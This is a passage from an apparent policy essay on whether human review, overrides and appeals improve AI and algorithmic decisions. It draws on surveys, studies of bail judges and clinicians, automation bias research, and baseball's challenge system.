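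A larger study, *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024), separated people's preferences from their guesses about performance. Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson asked 9,000 people in the United States to choose between decision-makers profiled in pairs. The decisions were about either releasing defendants before trial or approving bank loans. Each profile showed whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, the rate of crime or loan default among the people approved, and the rates at which the decision-maker wrongly turned down white people and members of minorities.

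Bansak and Paulson found that when a human and an algorithm performed equally well, people tended to favour the human. This tendency came from a group who expected humans to do better in the real world, despite the equal figures they were shown. A second group expected algorithms to do better and favoured the algorithm. Both groups wanted much the same performance from whoever decided. If Bansak and Paulson are right, much of the public disagreement about AI decisions is about facts, and evidence on error rates could in principle change people's minds.

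People also choose algorithms more readily when they keep some control. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people a prediction task and let them take recommendations from an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time. That share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation, although being able to adjust it made the final decisions less accurate. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) report three experiments in which a total of 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic choices. They found little sign that participants disliked algorithms by default. Participants weighed how much control they would keep against how good the result would be, and the balance depended on the context.

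In both studies, participants kept control themselves. Someone who likes being able to adjust a recommendation about her own savings hasn't said whether a caseworker should be able to adjust a decision about her rent. The results therefore don't show that people want human oversight at a benefits agency, where the claimant can't change the decision herself.

Schaap and Bosse also point out a flaw in some older studies that found people averse to algorithms. Those studies described the human's expertise but gave less information, or none, about the algorithm's accuracy, so participants had good reason to choose the human. The traffic court and loan scenarios avoid that problem, but they were run before the public had used chatbots, and it isn't clear which way that experience would shift the results.

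### What the general public says

National surveys reach more typical samples, but their questions are vaguer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), written with the Alan Turing Institute, covers people's awareness of, experience with and attitudes towards eight uses of AI. The survey was designed to include groups that surveys often miss: people with low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the fieldwork took place in November 2024 with a panel recruited by probability sampling, which makes the results more reliable than those of a typical online poll.

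In a November 2022 survey of more than 4,000 adults in Britain, 59 percent said they would be more comfortable with AI if there were clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 2023). In the same survey, 62 percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. That share rose to 72 percent in the next survey, which questioned 3,513 UK residents (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025).

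That is a large share, but the question combined an appeal with a human, so the answers don't show whether people wanted an appeal, a human to hear it, or both. The question also left out how much the procedures would cost and how long they would take, and most people will agree to a safeguard when no downside is mentioned.

*Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta. Only 40 percent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41 percent believed that AI was dangerous and that the public sector shouldn't use it. Many respondents wanted the public to have a greater voice in decisions about AI. This differs from a right to appeal, because a citizens' panel might persuade an agency not to buy a system but won't reverse a decision to refuse a claimant help with her rent.

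Some people would also like AI to reason more like they do. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, described three equally accurate types of AI to 150 people in the United States. The first couldn't explain how it reached its result. The other two explained themselves accurately, but the second reasoned in a way that might seem foreign, while the third was designed to reason as a thoughtful, informed person would. Significant majorities preferred the human-like reasoner in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, the allocation of medical resources and military targeting. Weather prediction was among the areas where people were least likely to care.

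The participants also rated what they would want from an AI that allocates kidneys. Most called accuracy essential. More than half said truthful explanations, a way to adjust the AI's reasoning, and correction of systematic errors were essential or very desirable. A quarter thought it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information.

This was a small pilot study in a paper that argues for building such systems, and it asked people to imagine using an AI more than being subject to one. Still, it suggests that people want a human reviewer partly because they want reasoning they can follow. If an AI could give truthful explanations that people could follow, some of the demand for a human might disappear. But Keswani and colleagues also review evidence that language models' explanations often don't match how the models reached their answers.

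### What professionals say

Professionals have a different stake because an AI might take over their decisions or check them. Software developers are among the first to face this on a large scale. For *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) emailed 8,000 developers at Microsoft and analysed answers from 448. For each main type of work they did, developers described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers by the most autonomy the developer would accept, and two researchers checked a sample and largely agreed with the models' classifications.

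In 74 percent of the answers, developers wanted nothing to take effect without a human's approval, which makes the human a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms. In another 10 percent, they would let the AI go ahead unless a human vetoed it, which makes the human a "switch." In the remaining 16 percent, they would accept full automation.

Developers' willingness to accept more AI autonomy varied widely by type of work. Compared with ordinary development, the odds of accepting more autonomy were 1.67 times as high for testing, code review and security, 0.42 times as high for design and planning, and 0.33 times as high for a group of tasks that included mentoring and communication. Developers with more experience of AI tools, and those more comfortable with risk, would accept more autonomy. The survey can't show whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who trust it use it more.

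Developers who identified strongly with a task were less willing to let the AI decide, and those who found a task demanding were more willing. Whether they thought the task was valuable made no significant difference. Feeling accountable made them less willing to let AI produce work at all. One wrote that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Elish would recognise this as a sensible fear of the "moral crumple zone", where a person is blamed for the failures of an automated system they had little control over.

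Professionals who want to keep control may be protecting the quality of the work, but they may also be protecting a part of the job they enjoy. If caseworkers are like developers in this respect, their support for giving a human the final say is partly about their own working lives. Employers should take that legitimate interest seriously, but it gives claimants no reason to expect better decisions.

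The comparison is also loose because developers approve code, and few of them decide whether a particular person gets her rent. They all worked for one company that sells AI tools, where enthusiasm for AI may be above average, so developers elsewhere might want more control. Only 14.9 percent of those invited responded, and Choudhuri and colleagues excluded more than half of the responses, mostly because the written answers had too little content.

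The evidence on doctors is patchier. The psychiatrist in Jordan who expected to be liable for bad AI advice had a reason to keep control that resembles the developers' concern about approval. Studies reviewed by Keswani and colleagues suggest that medical professionals also want an AI to reason in familiar ways. Physicians wanted explanations in language that fits their practice, and dermatologists trusted a system for diagnosing melanoma more when its explanations overlapped with their own. Experts in military medical triage were more willing to delegate to an AI that seemed to decide as they would.

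This is understandable, but it could make a second opinion less useful. An AI that reasons just like a dermatologist will tend to miss the same melanomas. The system helps patients most when it detects something the doctor doesn't, but that is also when the doctor is least inclined to trust it.

### How the groups compare

People affected by AI decisions and professionals both say they want human control, but they mean different things by it. Claimants want to be able to reopen a decision after the agency has made it, while caseworkers want to approve it before it goes out and may not want anyone to reopen it afterwards. The Microsoft survey didn't cover whether developers think the people affected by their work should be able to challenge it, so it can't show how professionals in general feel about that.

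The general public differs somewhat from both groups. People answer surveys as both citizens and potential claimants, and they can ask for laws, appeals and public consultation all at once. When researchers make them choose between options with stated prices and error rates, many accept a decision made without a human. Differences in the questions therefore partly explain why a majority would like appeals to a human, yet a majority would also let an algorithm decide a loan.

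Surveys are less useful for learning what deployers want, because deployers mostly express their views in lobbying and consultations, where they have a reason to exaggerate. Companies, individuals and other organisations responded to the Australian discussion paper. Lyons and colleagues found that respondents generally described contestability as a way to protect individuals and as similar to existing ways of contesting human decisions. But an organisation can easily agree with a principle in a consultation without committing to pay for reviewers.

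### Wanting a human, wanting a say and wanting to win

Suppose the benefits claimant and her neighbour both say in a survey that they want a human to review their refusals. The claimant earns $1,700 and wants somebody to read her letter, while the neighbour really does earn $2,600 and hopes a kind official will overlook it. They gave the same answer, but an agency has good reason to satisfy only the claimant.

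The 2022 choice experiment partly separates these motives because it varied who reviewed the decision separately from whether people could participate. People cared about both, so they don't prefer a human reviewer only because they want to be heard. If people's own accounts of dignity and understanding are accurate, they also don't prefer one only because they want to win. But the three motives overlap a great deal. People may expect a human to listen better, and may expect to win if someone listens.

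A sharper test would make people choose between a human reviewer and other things they may want from an appeal. Researchers could offer a human reviewer who reverses 10 percent of refusals or an AI reviewer that reverses 20 percent, and see how many still pick the human. They could then offer a human who only rereads the file or an AI that asks questions and considers new documents. Current language models can hold such a conversation, whereas the software most participants had in mind in 2022 could not. If many people chose the AI in the second test, that would suggest they mainly wanted a say.

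An agency can respond to each motive differently. A claimant who wants a say needs a way to submit evidence and a reviewer, human or not, who must respond to it. A claimant who wants a human for the sake of dignity needs a person who has time for her. The neighbour who wants to win is entitled only to a fair review, though he will probably think it was unfair.

### What preferences can justify

Bambauer and Risch argue that policymakers should respect people's preferences partly because people are usually the best judges of their own interests. In their scenarios, the trade-offs affected only the person choosing. If a borrower prefers a cheap decision from an algorithm to a costly one from a loan officer, it is hard to see why a regulator should stop her. By the same reasoning, another borrower should be free to pay extra for the loan officer.

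The argument for following the preferences of the person affected doesn't extend to decisions that also affect others. A defendant might prefer whichever judge is more likely to release him, but the public also has an interest in whether he commits another crime. His preference deserves some weight, but a survey showing what defendants prefer wouldn't justify letting him choose his judge.

Preferences are also poor evidence about which reviewer makes better decisions. Bansak and Paulson's participants disagreed about whether humans or algorithms perform better, so some of them must have been wrong. If most people came to believe that human reviewers were more accurate, that belief would not give an agency a reason to expect fewer mistakes from hiring more human reviewers. It would give the agency a reason to check whether the belief was true and, if it was not, to publish the figures.

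Preferences can support giving people a choice, at least where the options are affordable and nobody else loses by them. In the traffic court survey, 56 percent of people wanted a human and 44 percent wanted the algorithm, so imposing either one on everyone would have disappointed many people. The agency could let a claimant decide whether a person or an AI reviews her refusal. It would then need to consider the default, because about 60 percent of people in that survey stayed with the decision-maker they were first given. Brookings suggests a form that has no default, so people have to choose, and that plainly states what each option costs and how often it is wrong. An agency can't honestly state those error rates until it has measured how often its own reviewers make mistakes.

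## Whether human overrides make decisions better or worse

Caseworkers at the benefits agency can override the AI without a complaint from a claimant, and each override may correct a mistake or create one. Whether the agency gains from these overrides depends on how often the caseworkers are right when they make them.

### When an override rule helps

Suppose a decision has only two possible results, so that whenever a caseworker and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If caseworkers override n decisions and are right in a share p of them, the number of correct decisions changes by

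n × (2p − 1)

This is positive only if p is more than one half. The formula doesn't include the caseworkers' accuracy across all their cases, so they can be much less accurate than the AI overall and still improve its decisions, as long as they override it only when they have good reason.

In this invented example, caseworkers disagree with the AI about 100 claims.

| Why the caseworker disagrees | Claims | Caseworker right | AI right | Effect of overriding |
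|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has evidence the AI hasn't seen | 20 | 17 | 3 | 14 fewer mistakes |
| Reads the same file differently | 80 | 24 | 56 | 32 more mistakes |
| All disagreements | 100 | 41 | 59 | 18 more mistakes |

If the agency lets caseworkers override the AI whenever they disagree, it makes 18 more mistakes than it would with no overrides. If it allows overrides only when caseworkers have new evidence, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, it makes 14 fewer.

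The formula counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes may be worse than others. If wrongly refusing someone help with rent is four times as bad as wrongly granting it, a caseworker who turns refusals into approvals does more good than harm as long as she is right about more than one in five of the refusals she overturns.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. In 171 cases only the AI was right at first, and in 48 only the doctor was. The doctors ended up with the wrong answer in 61 of the cases the AI had right, and kept their own correct answer in 31 of the cases it had wrong. They therefore rejected the AI's answer 92 times and were right to do so about a third of the time.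 Always accepting its answer in these cases would have given them 30 more correct answers.

### Bail judges

The most careful field evidence against overrides comes from US courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, and the law let them consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A points-based tool, far simpler than current AI, scored these risks from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

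It is hard to tell whether such overrides were mistakes, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge may also depart from the tool because she is more lenient, not because she thinks she predicts better. Angelova and colleagues accounted for leniency by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested had the tool released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. To estimate the missing outcomes, they used the court's shift system, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from those judges.

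In one study of judges, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining 10 percent did better than the tool.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the tool left out. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also started detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

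A court might therefore want to let only its best judges override. But Angelova and colleagues could estimate the number of good judges much more reliably than they could identify them. The better judges didn't differ from the others in years of experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes and took place over a video link, so the judges had little chance to learn anything new about the defendant. Their record is good evidence about officials who reread a file, but weaker evidence about officials who gather new information, such as a caseworker who phones the claimant's former employer.

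Overrides can also help some groups more than others. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases, but judges followed them unevenly, and the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores grew. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Virginia judges who used a risk tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

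### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The study counted an exception whenever a manager passed over an applicant for someone with a worse rating. Across 445 managers, a one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with 6 to 7 percent shorter job durations. This matters to these employers because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first few weeks were paid training.

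Managers who made exceptions may have had weak green applicants. To check, Hoffman and colleagues compared people whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month with the lower-rated people hired ahead of them. Greens stayed 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed 12 percent longer. Greens stayed only 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate was uncertain. They also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because greens turned the job down. The pattern remained when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs.

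The study measures managers' decisions by what their employers wanted. A red-rated applicant who was hired through an exception and left after ten weeks counts against the manager, even though she may have been glad to have the ten weeks' pay.

### Child-welfare screeners

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether staff can tell when a tool is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 they began receiving a score from 1 to 20 for each call, which a statistical model calculated from administrative records. The fault made some of the scores wrong, though usually not by much. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

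Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers sent around 30 percent for investigation when the score was correct or too high, but almost 60 percent when it was too low. The investigations suggest that the workers were right. Among the families investigated in this range, the county provided services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

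County policy was to investigate calls with the highest scores unless a supervisor agreed not to. Workers sent 66 percent of all these calls for investigation, compared with 57 percent of those that had been scored that high by mistake. The difference is real but modest, and the mistaken scores may still have led to some needless investigations.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they heard the calls and could look up the underlying records, which were often correct even when the score was wrong. The workers had also learned the job before they had the tool, and those hired afterwards might not have known what to look for.

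Most of this analysis compares the workers' decisions with the output the model would have produced if it had been working properly. It is therefore good evidence that trained people can protect families from a broken tool, but it doesn't show that they would have made better decisions than a working one.

### Combining results from many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on AI that predates today's language models. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

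When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, the arrangement most override rules create.

One group of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, a deployer that buys an AI because its staff are bad at a task should not expect them to be good at catching the AI's mistakes.

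In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. They found much the same pattern, with people using AI doing better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The experiments also varied a great deal, and many had nothing to do with decisions about individuals.

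### What newer trials in medicine found

Doctors have taken part in more of these three-way comparisons than most other professionals. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, and access to the model made no significant difference. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial in which 70 clinicians worked with a custom GPT that commented in writing on where its diagnosis and theirs agreed and differed. The table also includes the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, whose published figures imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5 percent of the time.

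| Trial | AI system | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial, 50 doctors | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors alone |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians | Custom GPT | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 46 doctors | Llama 4 Scout with a search tool | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 87.5% |

Doctors gained much more from the AI in the two later trials, but they still did no better than the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the difference between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a small 2026 comparison, the AI alone scored 33.8 points, doctors with AI scored 33.6, and doctors alone scored 29.0.

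In a trial described by Stanford Medicine (2025), 46 doctors managed five cases based on real patients with a chatbot, and another 46 did so with only the internet and medical references. The chatbot alone outperformed the doctors who didn't have it, although one might expect doctors to add more when choosing a treatment than when naming a disease, because it involves more judgement. According to the trial's published report, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, the doctors took part between November 2023 and April 2024, so this result is also about an old model.

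Prepared cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask a patient. NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study that used real patients' records. One of the researchers thought the AI would have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, and nobody involved thought the results justified replacing doctors. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that an AI tool improved clinicians' decisions in working primary-care clinics but didn't significantly change short-term patient outcomes. Higher scores for decisions don't guarantee healthier patients, yet *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which reviews 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task.

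People and AI together sometimes do better than either alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals gave high marks for medical validity to about 85 percent of the explanations of end-of-life care that an AI drafted and a doctor revised, compared with 65 percent of those written by doctors alone and 53 percent of those written by the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model managed stock about 10 percent better than whichever did better alone, the people or the model. But a person can improve a draft or adjust an order by degrees, whereas someone who changes a yes-or-no decision has to replace it with the opposite answer.

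On balance, the newer evidence weakens the case for letting staff override the AI whenever they disagree, mainly because the AI is now more often better than they are, which leaves less room for bad overrides. Suppose an AI gets 200 claims in 1,000 wrong and a caseworker catches half of them. She can wrongly change up to 100 of the 800 correct decisions, or 12.5 percent, before she does more harm than good. If a better AI gets only 20 wrong and she still catches half, she can wrongly change only 10 of the 980 correct decisions, or about 1 percent. Newer models have overtaken the ones in these trials, so the margin for bad overrides is probably smaller now. This argument doesn't apply when the caseworker has information the AI hasn't seen, such as a letter.

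### Automation bias

People also fail to override when they should. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

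| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The system was a simulation, and radiologists might check more carefully when a patient's health depended on it. But doctors have made the same kind of mistake with real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a machine's incorrect diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary treatment.

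Explanations seem to make people agree with an AI more, even when it is wrong, so they may not help doctors spot bad reasoning as many people hope. Chanda and colleagues examined cases where the AI was wrong and the doctor was right. Doctors who thought one of the AI's sources supported its answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no such support. Apparent support also made doctors far more willing to accept the AI's correct answers. This benefit may be why Vaccaro and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis, found larger improvements over unaided humans when the AI explained itself.

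### Measuring rubber-stamping

Reviewers with automation bias may study a case and still be misled, but some reviewers hardly look at the case and simply rubber-stamp the result. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks, who had little time and feared trouble with their superiors, changed fewer than 1 in 100 of its results. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims flagged by a computer system over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Neither system was modern AI, but an agency could use a language model in the same way.

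In a 2024 trial, doctors spent an average of 519 seconds on each case with GPT-4 and 565 without it. They were volunteers and had an hour for up to six cases. A deployer that cites such a trial to defend its own human review should be able to show that its reviewers have a similar amount of time per case.

How often reviewers override an AI doesn't show whether they improve its decisions. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, even careful reviewers will rarely change anything, and reviewers who override it often may be rejecting correct decisions. In one trial described in *Man and machine* (2026), judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether they rejected the right 30 percent. To learn more, an agency could slip some files with known mistakes into its caseworkers' normal work and count how many they catch. It would also need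 to count how many correct decisions they wrongly change, since a caseworker could catch every planted mistake by rejecting everything.

Reviewers can also agree with an algorithm because it serves their own interests. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed. Doctors may similarly agree with recommendations because of the malpractice risk that Tacconelli and colleagues studied.

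### Green's objection to oversight policies

Many governments respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green thinks this can be worse than doing nothing. People are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they can't provide the protection the policy is meant to ensure. But the requirement makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool the public would otherwise reject. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to stop it.

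Green cites courts in several parts of the United States where judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. A reform meant to make bail fairer could therefore leave more people in jail than its designers intended, and a rule requiring human discretion would not have prevented that.

The hotline workers in Allegheny County are a partial answer to Green, since they resisted bad scores. But they did so without finding the fault that produced the scores, which supports the other half of the argument. Good overrides can hide a defect from the people who could repair it, because fewer families are harmed and nobody complains. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the data it was using.

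Green's proposal that agencies justify a tool before using it still leaves open whether an agency could meet that test with better-designed oversight.

### Designing better overrides

People usually suggest training first, but its content matters. The city in Angelova and colleagues' study had trained all its judges on how the risk scores worked, and 90 percent of them still did worse than the tool. A judge can understand a score without knowing which of her reasons for departing from it are good. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on relevant facts the tool omits, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, though they didn't test this. Caseworkers could also practise on old cases with known results, including some where the AI was wrong, and find out how often their overrides were right.

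Another proposal is to show the AI's answer only after the human has reached one, so that it can't influence the human's first impression. The evidence that this helps is weak. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, which was not a significant difference. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctors all answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers. A review of 52 healthcare studies, described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Answering first does leave a record of what the human would have decided, which an agency needs to tell whether a caseworker agrees with the AI or is accepting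 its answers without thinking.

Sending people only the cases the AI is unsure about would give them more time for each. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but they caution that this is a correlation. Stronger evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening that enrolled more than 100,000 women, starting in 2021. Software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and decided whether one or two radiologists would read it. Radiologists using the software found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings than under the usual system, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. But a radiologist still looked at every image. A benefits agency that sent caseworkers only the uncertain claims would have to add a random sample of the rest to catch any of the confident mistakes that Binns warned about.

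The agency could also require caseworkers to record a reason for each override. This would discourage overrides based only on a hunch and help the agency learn which reasons are reliable. But if overriding takes ten minutes of paperwork and agreeing takes one click, busy caseworkers may agree with the AI even when they think it is wrong. Requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements too would reduce this difference in effort. The agency could then phone employers about some of the overridden claims and compare the results by reason. If "the job has ended" turned out to be right nine times in ten and "the income looks too low" three times in ten, the agency could keep allowing overrides for the first reason, require new evidence for the second, and correct the job records that cause the AI's repeated errors.

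## How many errors appeals correct, and whose

An appeals process can correct only the mistakes that somebody challenges. People most often quote the reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that a reviewer changes, but it is easy to misread. A benefits agency that reverses half of the refusals people appeal may still have been right about nearly everyone it refused.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

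Suppose two agencies each refuse 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. One requires a long paper form to appeal, so few people do unless they have an excellent case. The other takes appeals by phone. For simplicity, assume reviewers at both always reach the right answer.

| | Paper form | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 50 | 50 |
| Appeals | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong refusals among the appeals | 16 | 45 |
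| Reversal rate | 80% | 22.5% |
| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 32% | 90% |

The first agency leaves far more people with a wrong refusal than the second, but only because its form discourages them from appealing. A newspaper that compared the two reversal rates would probably call the first agency a scandal, which would be only half right, since the two agencies are equally accurate.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. If a share w of the appealed decisions is wrong, and reviewers correct a share s of those but also reverse a share f of the right ones, then

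reversal rate = w × s + (1 − w) × f

A reversal rate of 80 percent could mean that 80 percent of the appealed decisions were wrong and the reviewers made no mistakes, or that two-thirds were wrong and the reviewers reversed 95 percent of those along with half of the correct ones. Reviewers who nearly always defer to the first decision would produce a low rate no matter how many of the decisions were wrong.

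A reversal can also result from new evidence, such as the letter about the claimant's second job, even if the AI made the best possible use of the record it had.

### Baseball, where cameras show who was right

In baseball, reversals can be compared with actual mistakes because cameras track every pitch. A human makes the first decision and a machine reviews it, the reverse of the arrangement at the benefits agency. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it missed. Since the start of the 2026 season, players in Major League Baseball (MLB) have been able to challenge these calls, and a tracking system decides each challenge in about 15 seconds.

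Baseball players challenged 10,557 calls in the regular season, and the automated ball-strike (ABS) system overturned 5,686 of them, or 54 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Umpires got 92.83 percent of calls right in 2025, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. The reversal rate is much higher than the error rate because players mostly challenge calls that look wrong to them.

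Data in *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) also allow an estimate of how many mistakes the challenges missed. The paper covers 983 games from the second half of the season, with 143,126 calls of the kind players may challenge. Players challenged 4,516 of them, about 3 percent, and won 2,468 times. If umpires had been exactly as accurate as in 2025, they would have made about 10,300 mistakes in those games, and challenges would have corrected about a quarter of them. This estimate is rough, partly because the league redefined the strike zone in 2026. The true share is probably somewhat higher because umpires' calls moved closer to the machine's.

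One reason mistakes go uncorrected is that the league limits challenges. Each team starts with two and loses one only when a challenge fails (MLB, 2025). Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and they must do so immediately and without help. Teams therefore save challenges for later. The Arizona Diamondbacks told players not to challenge in the first five innings unless they were certain. By early July the team had the third-highest success rate in the league, 60.5 percent, and was tied for the fewest challenges, the Arizona Daily Star (2026) reports. In one June game its catcher didn't challenge a wrong call that, if corrected, would have put the hitter out, and the hitter hit a three-run home run off the next pitch. An assistant general manager compared a team with a very high success rate to a basketball player who makes 85 percent of his long shots and therefore isn't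 shooting enough.

A team should weigh what it gains by winning a challenge against what it loses by failing. If q is the chance of success, G the runs gained by correcting the call, and L the runs a team can expect to give up later by having one challenge fewer, a challenge is worthwhile when qG is greater than (1 − q)L. Rearranged, the condition is

q > L / (L + G)

Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, values a lost challenge at 0.2 runs in its *ABS Metrics Documentation*. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues compare two first-inning calls. Starling Marte did not challenge a third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base, although public tracking data placed the pitch outside the zone. Correcting that call would have been worth 0.782 runs. Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first strike with nobody on base, which was worth 0.032 runs. If a lost challenge is worth 0.2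 runs, Marte needed only a 20 percent chance of being right to justify a challenge, while Lowe needed 86 percent.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues also worked out when players should challenge if L changes as the game goes on. Had players followed this policy in the recorded games, they would have challenged more often and won a smaller share of their challenges, but recovered about 18.5 percent more runs. Players already seem to accept worse odds when more is at stake. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* shows that, through mid-June, challenges succeeded 55.1 percent of the time with the bases empty and 41.3 percent with the bases loaded.

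The same reasoning applies to the claimant. She risks some time on an appeal and could gain her rent, so she should appeal even if she thinks she will probably lose. An agency with a low reversal rate may therefore conclude that people are wasting its time, even though their appeals are sensible.

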